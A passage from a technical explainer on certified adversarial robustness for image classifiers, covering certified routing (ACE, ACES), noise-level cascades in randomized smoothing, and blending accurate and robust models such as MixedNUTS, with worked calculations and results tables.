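Such pictures have no certificate to lose, but sending them to the core network would make the choice of network depend on whether a proof succeeded. This is the mistake that makes cascades unsound, because an attacker could move a certified picture to a nearby point where the proof fails and the core network answers instead. The router has to follow a rule that can itself be bounded over the ball, and the system has to accept the router's choice even when no certificate follows.

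The router's threshold is one such rule, and the operator can change it after training. If the operator lowers it from 0 to −0.2, the whole range [−0.1, 1.1] lies above it, so the router selects the certification network throughout that range and the picture gets its certificate. The lower threshold also sends more pictures to the certification network, including some that this network misclassifies. Moving the threshold therefore trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy without retraining any network, as long as the same threshold applies to every input.

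### A separate network or an entropy threshold

Müller and colleagues tried two kinds of router. One is a separate selection network, a binary classifier that learns to predict whether a picture will be easy or hard to certify. To certify its choice, one bounds its score over the ball, as in the interval example. By default, the published code gives the selection network the same architecture as the certification network, so certifying a picture requires bound propagation through two networks of similar size.

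The other router needs no extra network. It uses the entropy of the certification network's output, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and ln 10, or about 2.30, if ten classes are equally likely. The router selects the certification network when H is at most a threshold θ, that is, when the network is confident enough. To certify this choice, one has to prove that H stays at or below θ everywhere in the ball.

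If the threshold is low enough, this proof also certifies the answer. The network's scores change continuously with the input, so its answer can only change where two classes tie for first place. At a tie, no class has a probability above one half, so −ln pⱼ is at least ln 2 for every class. The entropy is the average of −ln pⱼ weighted by the probabilities, so it is also at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If H provably stays below that value throughout the ball, no tie can occur there, and the answer is constant. The example threshold in eth-sri's instructions, 0.4, is low enough.

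The converse doesn't hold, because a network can be certified and still have high entropy. With two classes, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the top class, or a margin of 1.84 between the scores. The certification network's own certificate only requires a margin above zero. Suppose the margin is 3 at x and falls by at most 10 per unit of distance. The network alone is then certified up to a radius of 0.3, but the system only up to (3 − 1.84)/10, or about 0.12. The certified margin of 0.2 in the interval example was enough with a separate router, but with two classes and an entropy router it would allow an entropy of up to 0.69 and fail the test.

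With more classes, the required margin depends on how many rivals are close. One can convert the lowest proven margin over each rival to probabilities and compute their entropy. If the result is below ln 2, it is the highest entropy that the margins allow, because lowering a rival's score further only makes the network more confident. With ten classes and the same proven margin over all nine rivals, the margin must be about 4.8 to keep the entropy below 0.4.

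Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 raises its margins and lowers its entropy without changing its answers, so these numbers mean little on their own. Entropy routing depends on how well the network can separate pictures it can certify from those it can't, while keeping its entropy stable under perturbation. The same network also has to classify robustly, whereas a selection network only has to route.

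The separate network did better than the entropy router in ACE. Horváth and colleagues, who adapted the design to randomized smoothing in *Robust and Accurate*, report that the separate network performs "much better in the deterministic setting", but the entropy router was more effective in their own smoothed system. The entropy test requires larger margins, which may partly explain the separate network's advantage in ACE. The conflict between the certification network's two tasks may also contribute.

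### Training the parts

The core network and the certification network can be trained independently, and eth-sri suggests training them first. The router has to be trained after the certification network, because whether an image is easy to certify depends on the network that certifies it.

A selection network starts as a copy of the trained certification network, so its internal features already have tight bounds. The user can choose to retrain only its last layer. For the entropy router, the certification network itself is trained a second time with an added entropy term, typically weighted at 0.5. This term presumably lowers the entropy on images that the network should answer and raises it on the others.

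Ordinary training would produce a router whose choices are hard to certify, for the same reason that ordinary classifiers are. ACE therefore uses certified training for the router as well as for the certification network, with a choice of methods. Interval training minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

κ · (loss on the original picture) + (1 − κ) · (worst loss that the intervals allow).

Suppose a picture should go to the certification network, and the router's score is 0.5 with a range of [−0.1, 1.1]. Under the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), the loss is 0.47 on the original picture and 0.74 in the worst case, where the score is −0.1. Reducing the worst-case loss raises the lower limit of the score, as certification requires. Training starts with κ = 1, so that the network first learns the task without perturbations, and then gradually lowers κ while the radius grows.

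The other method is COLT, short for convex layerwise adversarial training. It propagates the ball of possible inputs through the first layers as a zonotope, searches the zonotope for the point that maximises the loss, and trains the remaining layers on the points it finds. It then freezes the next layer and repeats the process from there. COLT doesn't have to minimise a loose bound on the whole network's worst-case loss, because the search uses particular points. An additional loss term encourages the input to each ReLU unit to keep the same sign throughout the ball, so that the unit is exactly linear there and the zonotope loses no precision. At test time, the code uses zonotopes for networks trained with COLT and plain intervals for those trained with interval bounds.

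If the core network has no certificates, proving that the router always selects it does not help certify the prediction. The router could therefore be trained mainly to keep its score positive around pictures that the certification network can certify, even if its choices are unstable elsewhere.

The certification network can also work at a lower image resolution than the core network, which makes large images more manageable. The proof then has to cover the resizing step. This is easy under the ℓ∞ norm if each pixel in the small image is an average of several original pixels. When no original pixel changes by more than ε, no average does either, so a certificate at radius ε on the small image is also valid for the original. A resizing method that gives some pixels negative weights can amplify changes, so it would need a certificate at a larger radius on the small image.

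### Evaluating the system

An experimenter can evaluate the core network separately from the router and the certification network, then combine the results. This gives the same clean and certified accuracies as a joint test, because clean accuracy depends only on the router's choice and the core and certification networks' answers on each original picture, and certified accuracy doesn't depend on the core network at all. Trying a new core network therefore doesn't require repeating any of the proofs.

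Accuracy under attack is different because the attacker has to steer the router and fool the selected network with the same perturbation. Attacking them separately may find one perturbation that reaches the core network and another that fools it, even when no single perturbation does both. The code offers two estimates based on separate evaluation, one using an attack and the other a proof to determine which networks the attacker can reach. According to eth-sri, both usually underestimate accuracy under attack by a notable amount.

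Müller and colleagues report 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. They describe this as the first result to combine high clean accuracy with non-trivial certified robustness at this radius, and note that earlier certified networks lost much more clean accuracy for similar certified accuracy.

The system classifies 90.1% of pictures correctly, and its answers are both correct and certified on 27.5% of all pictures, so about three in ten of its correct answers come with a certificate. The other correct answers, 62.6% of all pictures, come from the remaining 72.5%, where the system is right about 86% of the time. This is lower than its overall accuracy because it leaves out the certified correct pictures, on which the system by definition makes no mistakes.

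The figures also imply that the certification network has a certified accuracy of at least 27.5% on its own, and that the router's choice is certified on at least 27.5% of pictures. They don't show which of the two limited the result. A better router wouldn't help if the certification network was the limit, but a weak router could leave many of a strong network's certificates unused.

Certification networks have improved since 2021. ACE has 11.3 points more clean accuracy than the best seven-layer network in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues at the same radius, but 36.9 points less certified accuracy. Because ACE accepts any certifiable network, it could use the newer one, which would raise the ceiling on its certified accuracy to 64.41%. A router trained for the new network would determine how close ACE came to that ceiling.

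## How does certified routing work with randomized smoothing?

Bound propagation limits ACE's router and certification network to fairly small models. Randomized smoothing works with any network, so it can extend the same design to harder tasks such as ImageNet. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth and colleagues built such a system, called ACES, which uses the same formula as ACE. Its router and certification network each decide by majority vote over noisy copies of the picture, while the core network runs once, on the unaltered picture.

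Smoothing the whole routed system as one base classifier would be simpler, but the core network would then have to classify noisy copies of the input, which ordinary networks do badly. In Horváth and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 trained without noise had 13.0% clean accuracy when smoothed with σ = 0.25, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Smoothing the other two parts separately avoids this problem. It also makes a large core network practical, because evaluating it once takes little compute next to 100,000 evaluations of the certification network.

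### From two votes to one certificate

ACES first runs the router and the certification network on 100 noisy copies of the input to choose two candidates, the network that the router selects most often and the class that the certification network predicts most often. It then draws 100,000 new copies, counts the votes for each candidate, and computes lower confidence bounds on their true vote shares, pS for the router's candidate and pA for the certification network's. The second sample has to be new because the bounds are valid only if the candidates were fixed before the count.

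A vote is clear if its lower bound is above one half. The result depends on which votes are clear.

| Router's vote | Certification network's vote | ACES returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, for the certification network | Clear | The certification network's class, with a radius |
| Clear, for the certification network | Not clear | Abstention |
| Clear, for the core network | Any | The core network's class, radius 0 |
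| Not clear | Clear, same class as the core network | That class, radius 0 |
| Not clear | Anything else | Abstention |

In the first row, the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(min(pS, pA)),

which is the smaller of the router's radius and the certification network's. Suppose σ = 0.5, the router gives 99% of its votes to the certification network, and that network gives 95% of its votes to "cat". After the allowance for sampling error, the router's radius is about 1.14 and the network's about 0.81, so ACES certifies "cat" at radius 0.81. If the router's share were only 80%, its radius would be 0.41, and so would the system's.

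When the router is undecided but both networks return the same class, the prediction for the original image doesn't depend on the router. Its certified radius is still 0, because the core network has no certificate.

### Why the certificate holds, and what the second vote costs

Let α be the total error probability allowed for one picture. ACES computes each of the two bounds with error probability α/2. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them exceeds the true vote share is at most α/2 + α/2 = α. The union bound doesn't require the two errors to be independent, so both votes can use the same noisy copies.

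Suppose neither bound is too high and the router votes for the certification network. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed router makes the same choice at every input within σΦ⁻¹(pS), and the smoothed certification network returns the same class at every input within σΦ⁻¹(pA). The system therefore returns that class at every input within the smaller of these distances, and the certificate holds with confidence at least 1 − α. For an answer with radius 0, the guarantee is only that it is the system's true answer for the unaltered picture. This guarantee relies on a single bound, so its error probability is at most α/2.

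Halving the error probability makes each test slightly stricter. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share is α^(1/n), where α is the error probability. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.0005 reduces the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

Horváth and colleagues measured how much the stricter test lowers ACR by sending every image to the certification network, so that ACES behaved like a single smoothed network with that test. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the ACR of a SmoothAdv network fell from 0.844 to 0.841. On ImageNet, the ACR of Consistency networks fell from 0.512 to 0.509 at σ = 0.25, from 0.806 to 0.800 at σ = 0.5 and from 1.023 to 0.997 at σ = 1.0. The paper attributes all three ImageNet losses to the stricter test, but the test can't fully explain the last one. With the same number of noisy copies, it lowers an image's radius by at most about 0.024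 at σ = 1.0, and only 43.2% of the images were classified correctly to begin with. The stricter test therefore accounts for at most 0.010 of the 0.026 drop.

### Routing by entropy under noise

The main version of ACES uses the entropy router. For each noisy copy, the router votes for the certification network if the entropy of that network's output is at most a threshold θ. Horváth and colleagues divide the entropy by its largest possible value, so θ runs from 0 to 1. At θ = 0 the core network classifies every input, and at θ = 1 the certification network does.

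The median entropy of the copies is below the threshold exactly when a majority of the copies have entropy below it. Certifying the choice at a larger radius requires a larger majority. For example, at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, slightly more than Φ(2) = 97.7% of the copies must have an entropy of at most θ.

The entropy router also lets an evaluator test many thresholds from one run. For each test image, the evaluator stores the class and entropy that the certification network gives for every noisy copy, along with the core network's single answer. Recounting these stored results for each threshold gives the whole curve of clean accuracy against certified accuracy. As with ACE, the operator still has to use the same threshold for every input.

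Horváth and colleagues also trained a separate selection network. They ran the certification network on 1,000 noisy copies of every training image and labelled the image as suitable if the share of correct answers reached a cutoff of either 50% or 95%. The selection network then learned to predict this label, using the same architecture and training method as the certification network. The table compares the routers on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, all with the same certification and core networks.

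| Router | Clean accuracy | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy, θ = 0.2 | 96.4% | 0.247 | 24.8% |
| Selection network, 95% cutoff | 95.4% | 0.178 | 17.0% |
| Selection network, 50% cutoff | 95.2% | 0.141 | 14.2% |
| Entropy, θ = 0.4 | 90.4% | 0.358 | 35.8% |
| Selection network, 95% cutoff | 87.4% | 0.295 | 30.0% |
| Selection network, 50% cutoff | 87.2% | 0.301 | 31.0% |

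In each group of three rows, the entropy router is better on every measure. Müller and colleagues had found the opposite for ACE, and *Robust and Accurate* doesn't explain the reversal. One probable reason is that smoothing removes the need to bound the entropy over the whole ball. The selection network's labels may also be too optimistic, because they come from the certification network's own training images. With the 50% cutoff, a threshold of 0.3 already gave the same results as sending every test image to the certification network. The comparison covers only one dataset, one noise level and noise-only training, so a better-trained selection network might still do better than the entropy router.

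### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, the core network is EfficientNet-B7, a large ordinary classifier, and the certification network is a ResNet-50 trained with Consistency. The table shows results at σ = 0.5. The last column is the share of images that the router provably sends to the certification network for every perturbation within radius 1.0.

| θ | Clean accuracy | ACR | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 | Certified, radius 1.5 | Provably routed, radius 1.0 |
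| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 83.4% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 0.530 | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 0.682 | 41.2% | 35.8% | 30.0% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 0.744 | 44.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% | 62.8% |
| 0.6 | 57.2% | 0.799 | 48.8% | 42.0% | 34.6% | 97.4% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 0.800 | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.6% | 100% |

The first increases in θ add the most certified accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and brings certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 28.2%, two thirds of what the certification network achieves alone. The certification network gives a correct and certified answer on 89% of the images that the router provably sends to it. Raising θ to 0.3 adds 11.0 points of certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 11.2 points. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 adds only 3.0 points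 of certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 11.6.

The same threshold θ can send very different shares of images to the certification network, depending on how that network was trained. At θ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the ImageNet router sends 45.0% of images to the certification network with Consistency training, 35.0% with noise-only training and 24.6% with SmoothAdv. An operator therefore has to choose θ separately for each certification network.

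Horváth and colleagues also report that ACES has 15.8 points more clean accuracy than a single smoothed network with the same ACR. This comparison uses a single network at σ = 0.5 and an ACES system at σ = 1.0, which have similar ACRs (0.806 and 0.800) but very different certified accuracy at each radius. The single network has 57.0% clean accuracy and 42.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, but can't certify anything at radius 2.0. ACES has 72.8% clean accuracy, 28.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, and 20.2% at radius 2.0. The comparison is easier to interpret when both use σ = 0.5. In that case, ACES with θ = 0.3 has 11.8 points more clean accuracy than the single network and 3.0 points less certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

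For CIFAR-10, the core network is LaNet, an architecture found by automated search, with a clean accuracy of 99.0%. The certification networks are ResNet-110s. The table shows, for Consistency training, the threshold at each noise level that brings clean accuracy closest to 90%.

| σ | θ | Clean, ACES | Clean, certification network alone | Radius | Certified, ACES | Certified, certification network alone |
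| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 90.2% | 76.0% | 0.5 | 46.4% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 89.4% | 65.8% | 1.0 | 26.4% | 33.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 88.8% | 46.4% | 2.0 | 10.0% | 17.2% |

At about 90% clean accuracy, ACES keeps roughly four fifths of the certificates in the first two rows but less than three fifths in the last row. A certification network that handles strong noise misclassifies more clean images, so the router has to send it fewer images to keep clean accuracy high.

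All these figures come from 500 test images per dataset, taking every 20th image from the CIFAR-10 test set and every 100th from the ImageNet test set. Each image changes a figure by 0.2 percentage points, and the standard error of a figure such as 80.0% or 28.2% is about two points. Differences between thresholds are more reliable because every threshold is tested on the same images.

Processing the 500 images on one graphics card took 23.8 hours for ImageNet and 10.8 hours for CIFAR-10, or about 171 and 78 seconds per image. These times cover both certification and prediction for more than 100 thresholds. Most of the computation is the same as for a single smoothed network, because the entropy router reuses the certification network's outputs. A separate selection network of the same size would roughly double the computation. In use, however, even an image routed to the core network must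 first pass through the certification network many times, because the router uses the resulting vote. Horváth and colleagues presented ACES as a workshop poster in April 2022, and later work has taken a different approach to smoothed routing.

### Routing between noise levels

Later systems choose between several smoothed classifiers with different noise levels, so that every branch can supply certificates. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) arranges these classifiers in a cascade. The cascade starts with the largest σ and accepts that classifier's answer if one class has more than half the votes. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller σ, and it abstains if no classifier has a majority.

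The cascades of Wong and colleagues were unsound because an earlier member could start to answer after a small perturbation. Jeong and Shin include this possibility in the radius. Suppose the cascade stops at noise level σₖ with the answer "cat". Its radius is the smallest of

σₖΦ⁻¹(p) and σᵢΦ⁻¹(1 − qᵢ),

where p is a lower bound on the vote share for "cat" at σₖ, and qᵢ is an upper bound on the share of any other class at an earlier noise level σᵢ. The second expression is the distance within which no other class can gain a majority at σᵢ. An earlier classifier may start to answer "cat", since this leaves the result unchanged. For example, let the classifier with σ = 0.25 give "cat" 99% of its votes, after the one with σ = 1.0 gave "dog" 40% and no class a majority. The first classifier's own radius is 0.58, but "dog" could gain a majority at σ = 1.0 beyond a distance of 0.25, so the cascade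 certifies only 0.25.

The router in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) is closer to the one in ACES. A smoothed network picks a noise level for each image from a short list, and a classifier smoothed with that noise level gives the answer. The system's radius is again the smaller of the router's and the classifier's radii, each computed with half of the error probability. The noise level is constant within the router's radius, so the ordinary smoothing theorem applies. This avoids the limits that Súkeník and colleagues proved for a varying σ. Each noise level can also have its own classifier, in which case the system routes among several certifiable networks. Sun and colleagues present this as a generalisation of ACE, although ACES had already smoothed the router.

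The router's training targets are based on each training image's certified radius at every noise level, estimated from 100 noisy copies. The target probability for a noise level is proportional to exp(R), where R is the estimated radius at that level. If the radii at three noise levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target of 71%. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%, because choosing another level would reduce the radius by only 0.1.

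Both papers use a diffusion model to remove noise from images before passing them to a large pretrained classifier. The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Their classifiers differ, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Source | Model | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeong and Shin | σ = 0.25 only | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |
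| Jeong and Shin | σ = 0.5 only | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 0% |
| Jeong and Shin | σ = 1.0 only | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Jeong and Shin | Cascade of all three | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 14.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | σ = 0.5 only | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues | σ = 1.0 only | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Router, same classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 15.6% |
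| Sun and colleagues | Router, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

Routing between noise levels lets one system certify at both small and large radii, but at most individual radii some fixed σ does better. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the classifier with σ = 0.5 beats both routed versions at radii 0, 0.5 and 1.0, even though one of those was fine-tuned. The fixed classifier also does better on CIFAR-10, where its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 49.46%, compared with 45.27% for the fine-tuned router. Sun and colleagues highlight improvements of 15.6% to 20.0% on CIFAR-10, but these are relative gains over the cascade of Jeong and Shin, and the 15.6% at radius 0.5 is a gain of 6.1 percentage points. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 22.58 seconds with the router and 14.07 seconds with a fixed σ.

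Jeong and Shin also tested an uncertified core network as a fallback, which neither design normally includes. When the cascade abstains, an ordinary classifier with 85.2% clean accuracy answers instead. With a fine-tuned denoiser, the combination classified 83.2% of ImageNet images correctly, and the cascade's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 27.5%. These two figures come from different settings. The accuracy test used only 100 noisy copies per image, which makes the cascade abstain more often, so the ordinary classifier answers for more images.

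Sun and colleagues suggest that a smoothed router could also choose between networks with deterministic certificates, but leave this to future work. The router's certificate would have to cover the same perturbations as the networks' certificates. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this requires an ℓ2 radius of 2/255 · √3072, or about 0.43, because all 3,072 pixel values can change by 2/255 at once.

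## Can an accurate and a robust model be blended instead of chosen between?

A router gives each picture to one network and ignores the other. A blend runs both networks on every picture and mixes their output probabilities. Let g(i) be the probability that the accurate model gives class i, h(i) the probability from the robust model, and a a weight between 0 and 1. The blended probability of class i is

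(1 − a)·g(i) + a·h(i),

and the system returns the class with the highest total. Suppose a = 0.8 and the accurate model gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%. If the robust model gives "cat" 70%, the blend returns "cat" with 58%. If the robust model gives "cat" only 55%, the blend returns "dog" with 54%. The accurate model can overrule the robust one, but only when the robust one is unsure.

### A certificate that ignores the accurate model

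Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, prove that a blend can be certified without any knowledge of how the accurate model behaves. Let A be the class that the robust model returns at x, and B any rival. At a perturbed input x′, the blend's margin of A over B is

(1 − a)(g(A) − g(B)) + a(h(A) − h(B)).

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the most damage the accurate model can do is to give B everything and A nothing. The first term is then −(1 − a). The blend still prefers A if the robust model's margin, h(A) − h(B), is at least

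(1 − a)/a.

If that holds for every rival and every x′ in the ball, no behaviour of the accurate model can change the answer. (At exact equality, an accurate model that is completely sure of B produces a tie, so strictly the margin has to be slightly larger.)

With a = 0.8, the required margin is 0.25. If the robust model gives A 65% and B 30% at some point in the ball, it meets the requirement there, because A still leads the blend by 52% to 44% even if the accurate model gives B 100%. With a = 0.5, the required margin is 1, so the robust model would have to give A a probability of exactly 1 throughout the ball, which a network with finite scores never does. Below 0.5, the required margin exceeds 1 and certification is impossible.

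The condition is tight if one assumes nothing about the accurate model. If the robust model's margin falls below (1 − a)/a anywhere in the ball, some accurate model would flip the answer there. The blend uses probabilities instead of raw scores because an attacked network can produce arbitrarily large scores, and no fixed weight would bound their effect.

Bound propagation gives margins between scores, which have to be converted to probability margins. With two classes, a probability margin of 0.25 corresponds to a score margin of 0.51. With ten classes, if the proven score margin is the same over all nine other classes, it has to be about 1.47 to guarantee that probability margin. As with the entropy router, scaling up the scores makes the test easier to pass, but the accurate model can then correct fewer of the robust model's mistakes.

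### What blending costs in certified radius

If each of the robust model's class probabilities has a known Lipschitz constant, the certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals B, of

(h(A) − h(B) − (1 − a)/a) / (L(A) + L(B)).

This is the usual Lipschitz radius, with the required margin subtracted first. For a robust model built by randomized smoothing, Bai and colleagues derive a second formula, which replaces the usual radius with

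(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a·h(A)) − Φ⁻¹(a·h(B) + 1 − a)),

where B is the runner-up. This formula is valid but loses far more than necessary. Even if h(A) is 1, it can't certify a radius above σΦ⁻¹(a), or 0.84σ at a = 0.8. The proof first shrinks the robust model's outputs by the factor a and then applies a bound that lets the shrunken outputs range up to 1, although they can never exceed a.

Applying the smoothing theorem before shrinking anything gives a better result. If h(A) = p at x, then at distance r it is at least q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). All other classes together have at most 1 − q, so the margin is at least 2q − 1, which meets the requirement when q is at least 1/(2a). The certified radius is therefore

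σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2a))).

At a = 0.8, blending then reduces the certified radius by a fixed 0.32σ. The table compares the three formulas for σ = 0.5, with a probability of 99% for the top class and 1% for the runner-up.

| Formula | Robust model alone | Blend with a = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz constant of the smoothed probabilities | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Published smoothing formula | 1.16 | 0.41 |
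| Smoothing theorem applied before shrinking | 1.16 | 1.00 |

The certified results are mixed and depend on the formula used to compute the radius. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues blended an ordinary network with 97.25% clean accuracy and a smoothed one, choosing the blending weight a so that the blend matched the clean accuracy of a single smoothed network with a smaller noise level σ. With the Lipschitz formula, the blend certified more images at large radii and the single network more at small radii. With the published smoothing formula, which certifies larger radii for both systems, the single network certified more images.

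Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, repeat the comparison with a stronger accurate model and conclude from the Lipschitz curves that blending also improves the trade-off in the certified setting. Those curves are weak evidence for the claim. The Lipschitz formula caps a smoothed network's radius at 0.63σ, however confident its predictions are, so the single network has a lower cap because its σ is smaller. Anyone certifying that network would use the ordinary formula instead, because it gives much larger radii without extra computation.

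Both papers suggest that the blend does poorly under the smoothing formula because smoothed models are often right but unsure under large perturbations. That may be true, but some of the loss must come from the formula, and neither paper tries the tighter formula. The curves are also estimates, since both papers insert the average over 10,000 noisy copies directly into the formulas, without the confidence bound that a certificate needs.

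Whatever formula is used, a blend can only certify answers that the robust model would certify on its own, which is the same limit ACE has. When the accurate model corrects the robust model's mistake, the corrected answer has no certificate.

### Why a fixed weight works under attack

Most of the evidence for blending is about accuracy under attack and comes from robust models without certificates. Bai and colleagues combined two small residual networks on CIFAR-10. The accurate one classifies 95.28% of clean images correctly, but only 0.10% under a 20-step gradient attack. The robust one, made by adversarial training, classifies 83.53% correctly when clean and 44.17% under attack. As the robust model's weight in the blend, a, passes 0.5, accuracy under attack climbs quickly from near zero to more than 30%, while clean accuracy falls much more slowly.

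The robust model's confidence explains this. Its median margin is 0.933 on attacked images it still gets right, but only 0.378 on clean images it gets wrong. The required margin is 0.933 at a = 0.52 and 0.378 at a = 0.73. At any weight between these, more than half of the robust model's correct answers under attack have margins too large for the accurate model to overturn, and more than half of its clean mistakes have margins small enough to be corrected. These margins come from attacks, so the true worst-case margins may be smaller.

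Bai and colleagues tested three pairs of networks, covering both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and found that blending a pair could halve the robust model's clean error while keeping about 80% of its accuracy under attack.

### A weight that depends on the picture

Adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed weight with a small mixing network that takes intermediate features from both models and outputs a value of a for each picture. Ideally, a is low on clean pictures and high on attacked ones. Bai and colleagues prove that some function a(x) makes the system correct whenever either model is correct. Their proof constructs this function from the true labels, so it doesn't show that a network can learn one.

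The mixing network is also a new target, because an attacker can try to lower a so that the accurate model decides the output. Experiments on CIFAR-100, the version of CIFAR with 100 classes, measure this risk with three attacks. The first follows the gradients of both classifiers but not those of the mixing network. The second also follows the mixing network's gradients. The third is AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks.

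| Model | Clean | Mixing gradients hidden | All gradients | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model alone | 91.38% | – | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Robust model alone | 69.17% | – | 40.86% | 36.98% |
| Blend trained on the first attack | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% |
| Blend trained on the second attack | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% |
| Blend trained on AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% |

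The first blend looks almost as robust as the robust model, but its accuracy under attack falls by more than nine points when the attacker uses the mixing network's gradients. Training on stronger attacks recovers much of the loss. The last blend is 11.7 points more accurate than the robust model on clean data and 4.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack. A version of AutoAttack designed to lower *a* as well reduces the blend's accuracy only to 32.80%, but a different attack might reduce it further.

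With better base models, the gains on CIFAR-100 are similar. The best blend has 85.21% clean accuracy, about ten points more than its robust model, and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, about four points less. Clean accuracy has less room to improve on CIFAR-10, where the robust model already classifies 93.25% of clean images correctly. Blending raises this to 95.23% and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 68.06%.

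The certificate for a fixed weight doesn't carry over to a learned one, since a perturbation can change the weight a as well as the models' outputs. Bai and colleagues point out that enforcing a lower limit on the weight solves this. The required margin shrinks as a grows, so if a can never fall below a_min, a robust margin of (1 − a_min)/a_min is enough everywhere, and the proof doesn't have to analyse the mixing network. In their best models, the lower limits are 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.84 and 0.815 for the two CIFAR-100 systems, giving required margins of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.23. However, the robust models in these systems have no certificates, so the blends don't have them either.

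With this remedy, a learned weight certifies the same inputs as a fixed weight of a_min. When the mixing network raises a above a_min, it gives more weight to the model that is usually less accurate on clean images. The benefit of adapting the weight is therefore accuracy under attack. For adaptation to certify more inputs, one would have to prove a higher lower bound on a around particular inputs, for example by bound propagation through the mixing network.

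### MixedNUTS: changing the confidence instead of the weight

In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) return to a fixed weight. They leave both networks unchanged and reshape their outputs, which requires no further training. After reshaping, the accurate model puts all its probability on its top class, so it is equally confident whether it is right or under attack. For the robust model, they standardise the scores, shift them, push low values towards zero, and raise the rest to a power before scaling them. This enlarges large margins and shrinks small ones, which widens the gap between confident correct answers and less confident mistakes.

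A grid search over 512 combinations sets the transformation's three parameters. For each combination, the search picks *a* so that a chosen share of the robust model's correct answers under attack keep a margin of at least (1 − *a*)/*a*. For example, if the chosen share is 90% and 90% of the attacked answers have margins above 0.25, the search sets *a* to 0.8. It then selects the combination that leaves the fewest mistakes on clean inputs above that combination's margin threshold.

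The search assumes that the accurate model can correct any clean mistake whose margin is below the threshold, which isn't always true with more than two classes. Suppose the robust model gives three classes 50%, 45% and 5%, and the third is correct. The margin between the top two classes is only 0.05, but at a = 0.8, an accurate model that is certain of the third class raises that class to 24%, while the first class has 40%. The error affects the choice of parameters but not the certificate.

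On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust model and lost 0.87 points under attack. The measured loss depends on how well the attack handles the reshaped outputs, because an accurate model with all-or-nothing probabilities has no useful gradient. Bai and colleagues gave the attacker a smooth substitute for the blend. The blend's measured accuracy was 42.97% when the substitute included the robust model's transformation in full, and 41.80% when the attack could partly bypass that transformation.

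They add that the earlier certificates also apply to MixedNUTS. The margin condition does apply, but it has to hold for the transformed probabilities. The transformation steepens the robust model's outputs where it enlarges margins, so a Lipschitz constant computed for the original probabilities is no longer valid. The margins in the grid search come from attacks, so they can't replace a proof either.

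### Mixture-of-experts networks

A mixture-of-experts network extends the learned weight to many subnetworks, called experts. A gate uses the input to compute a weight w(k) for each expert. The weights add up to 1, and the network's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. A small perturbation to the input changes the network's output through both the experts and the weights.

For two experts, let m(1) and m(2) be their margins over a rival at x. Suppose each margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the first expert's weight has a Lipschitz constant of G. The mixture's margin then falls by at most

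(L + G·|m(1) − m(2)|)·r

within distance r of x. The gate's sensitivity is multiplied by the experts' disagreement, so a sensitive gate does no harm where the experts have equal margins. Suppose the margins are 4 and −1, the first expert has a weight of 0.8, and L = 1. The mixture's margin is 3. With fixed weights, the certified radius would also be 3. If G = 0.5, it is 3/3.5, or 0.86, and if G = 2, it is only 0.27.

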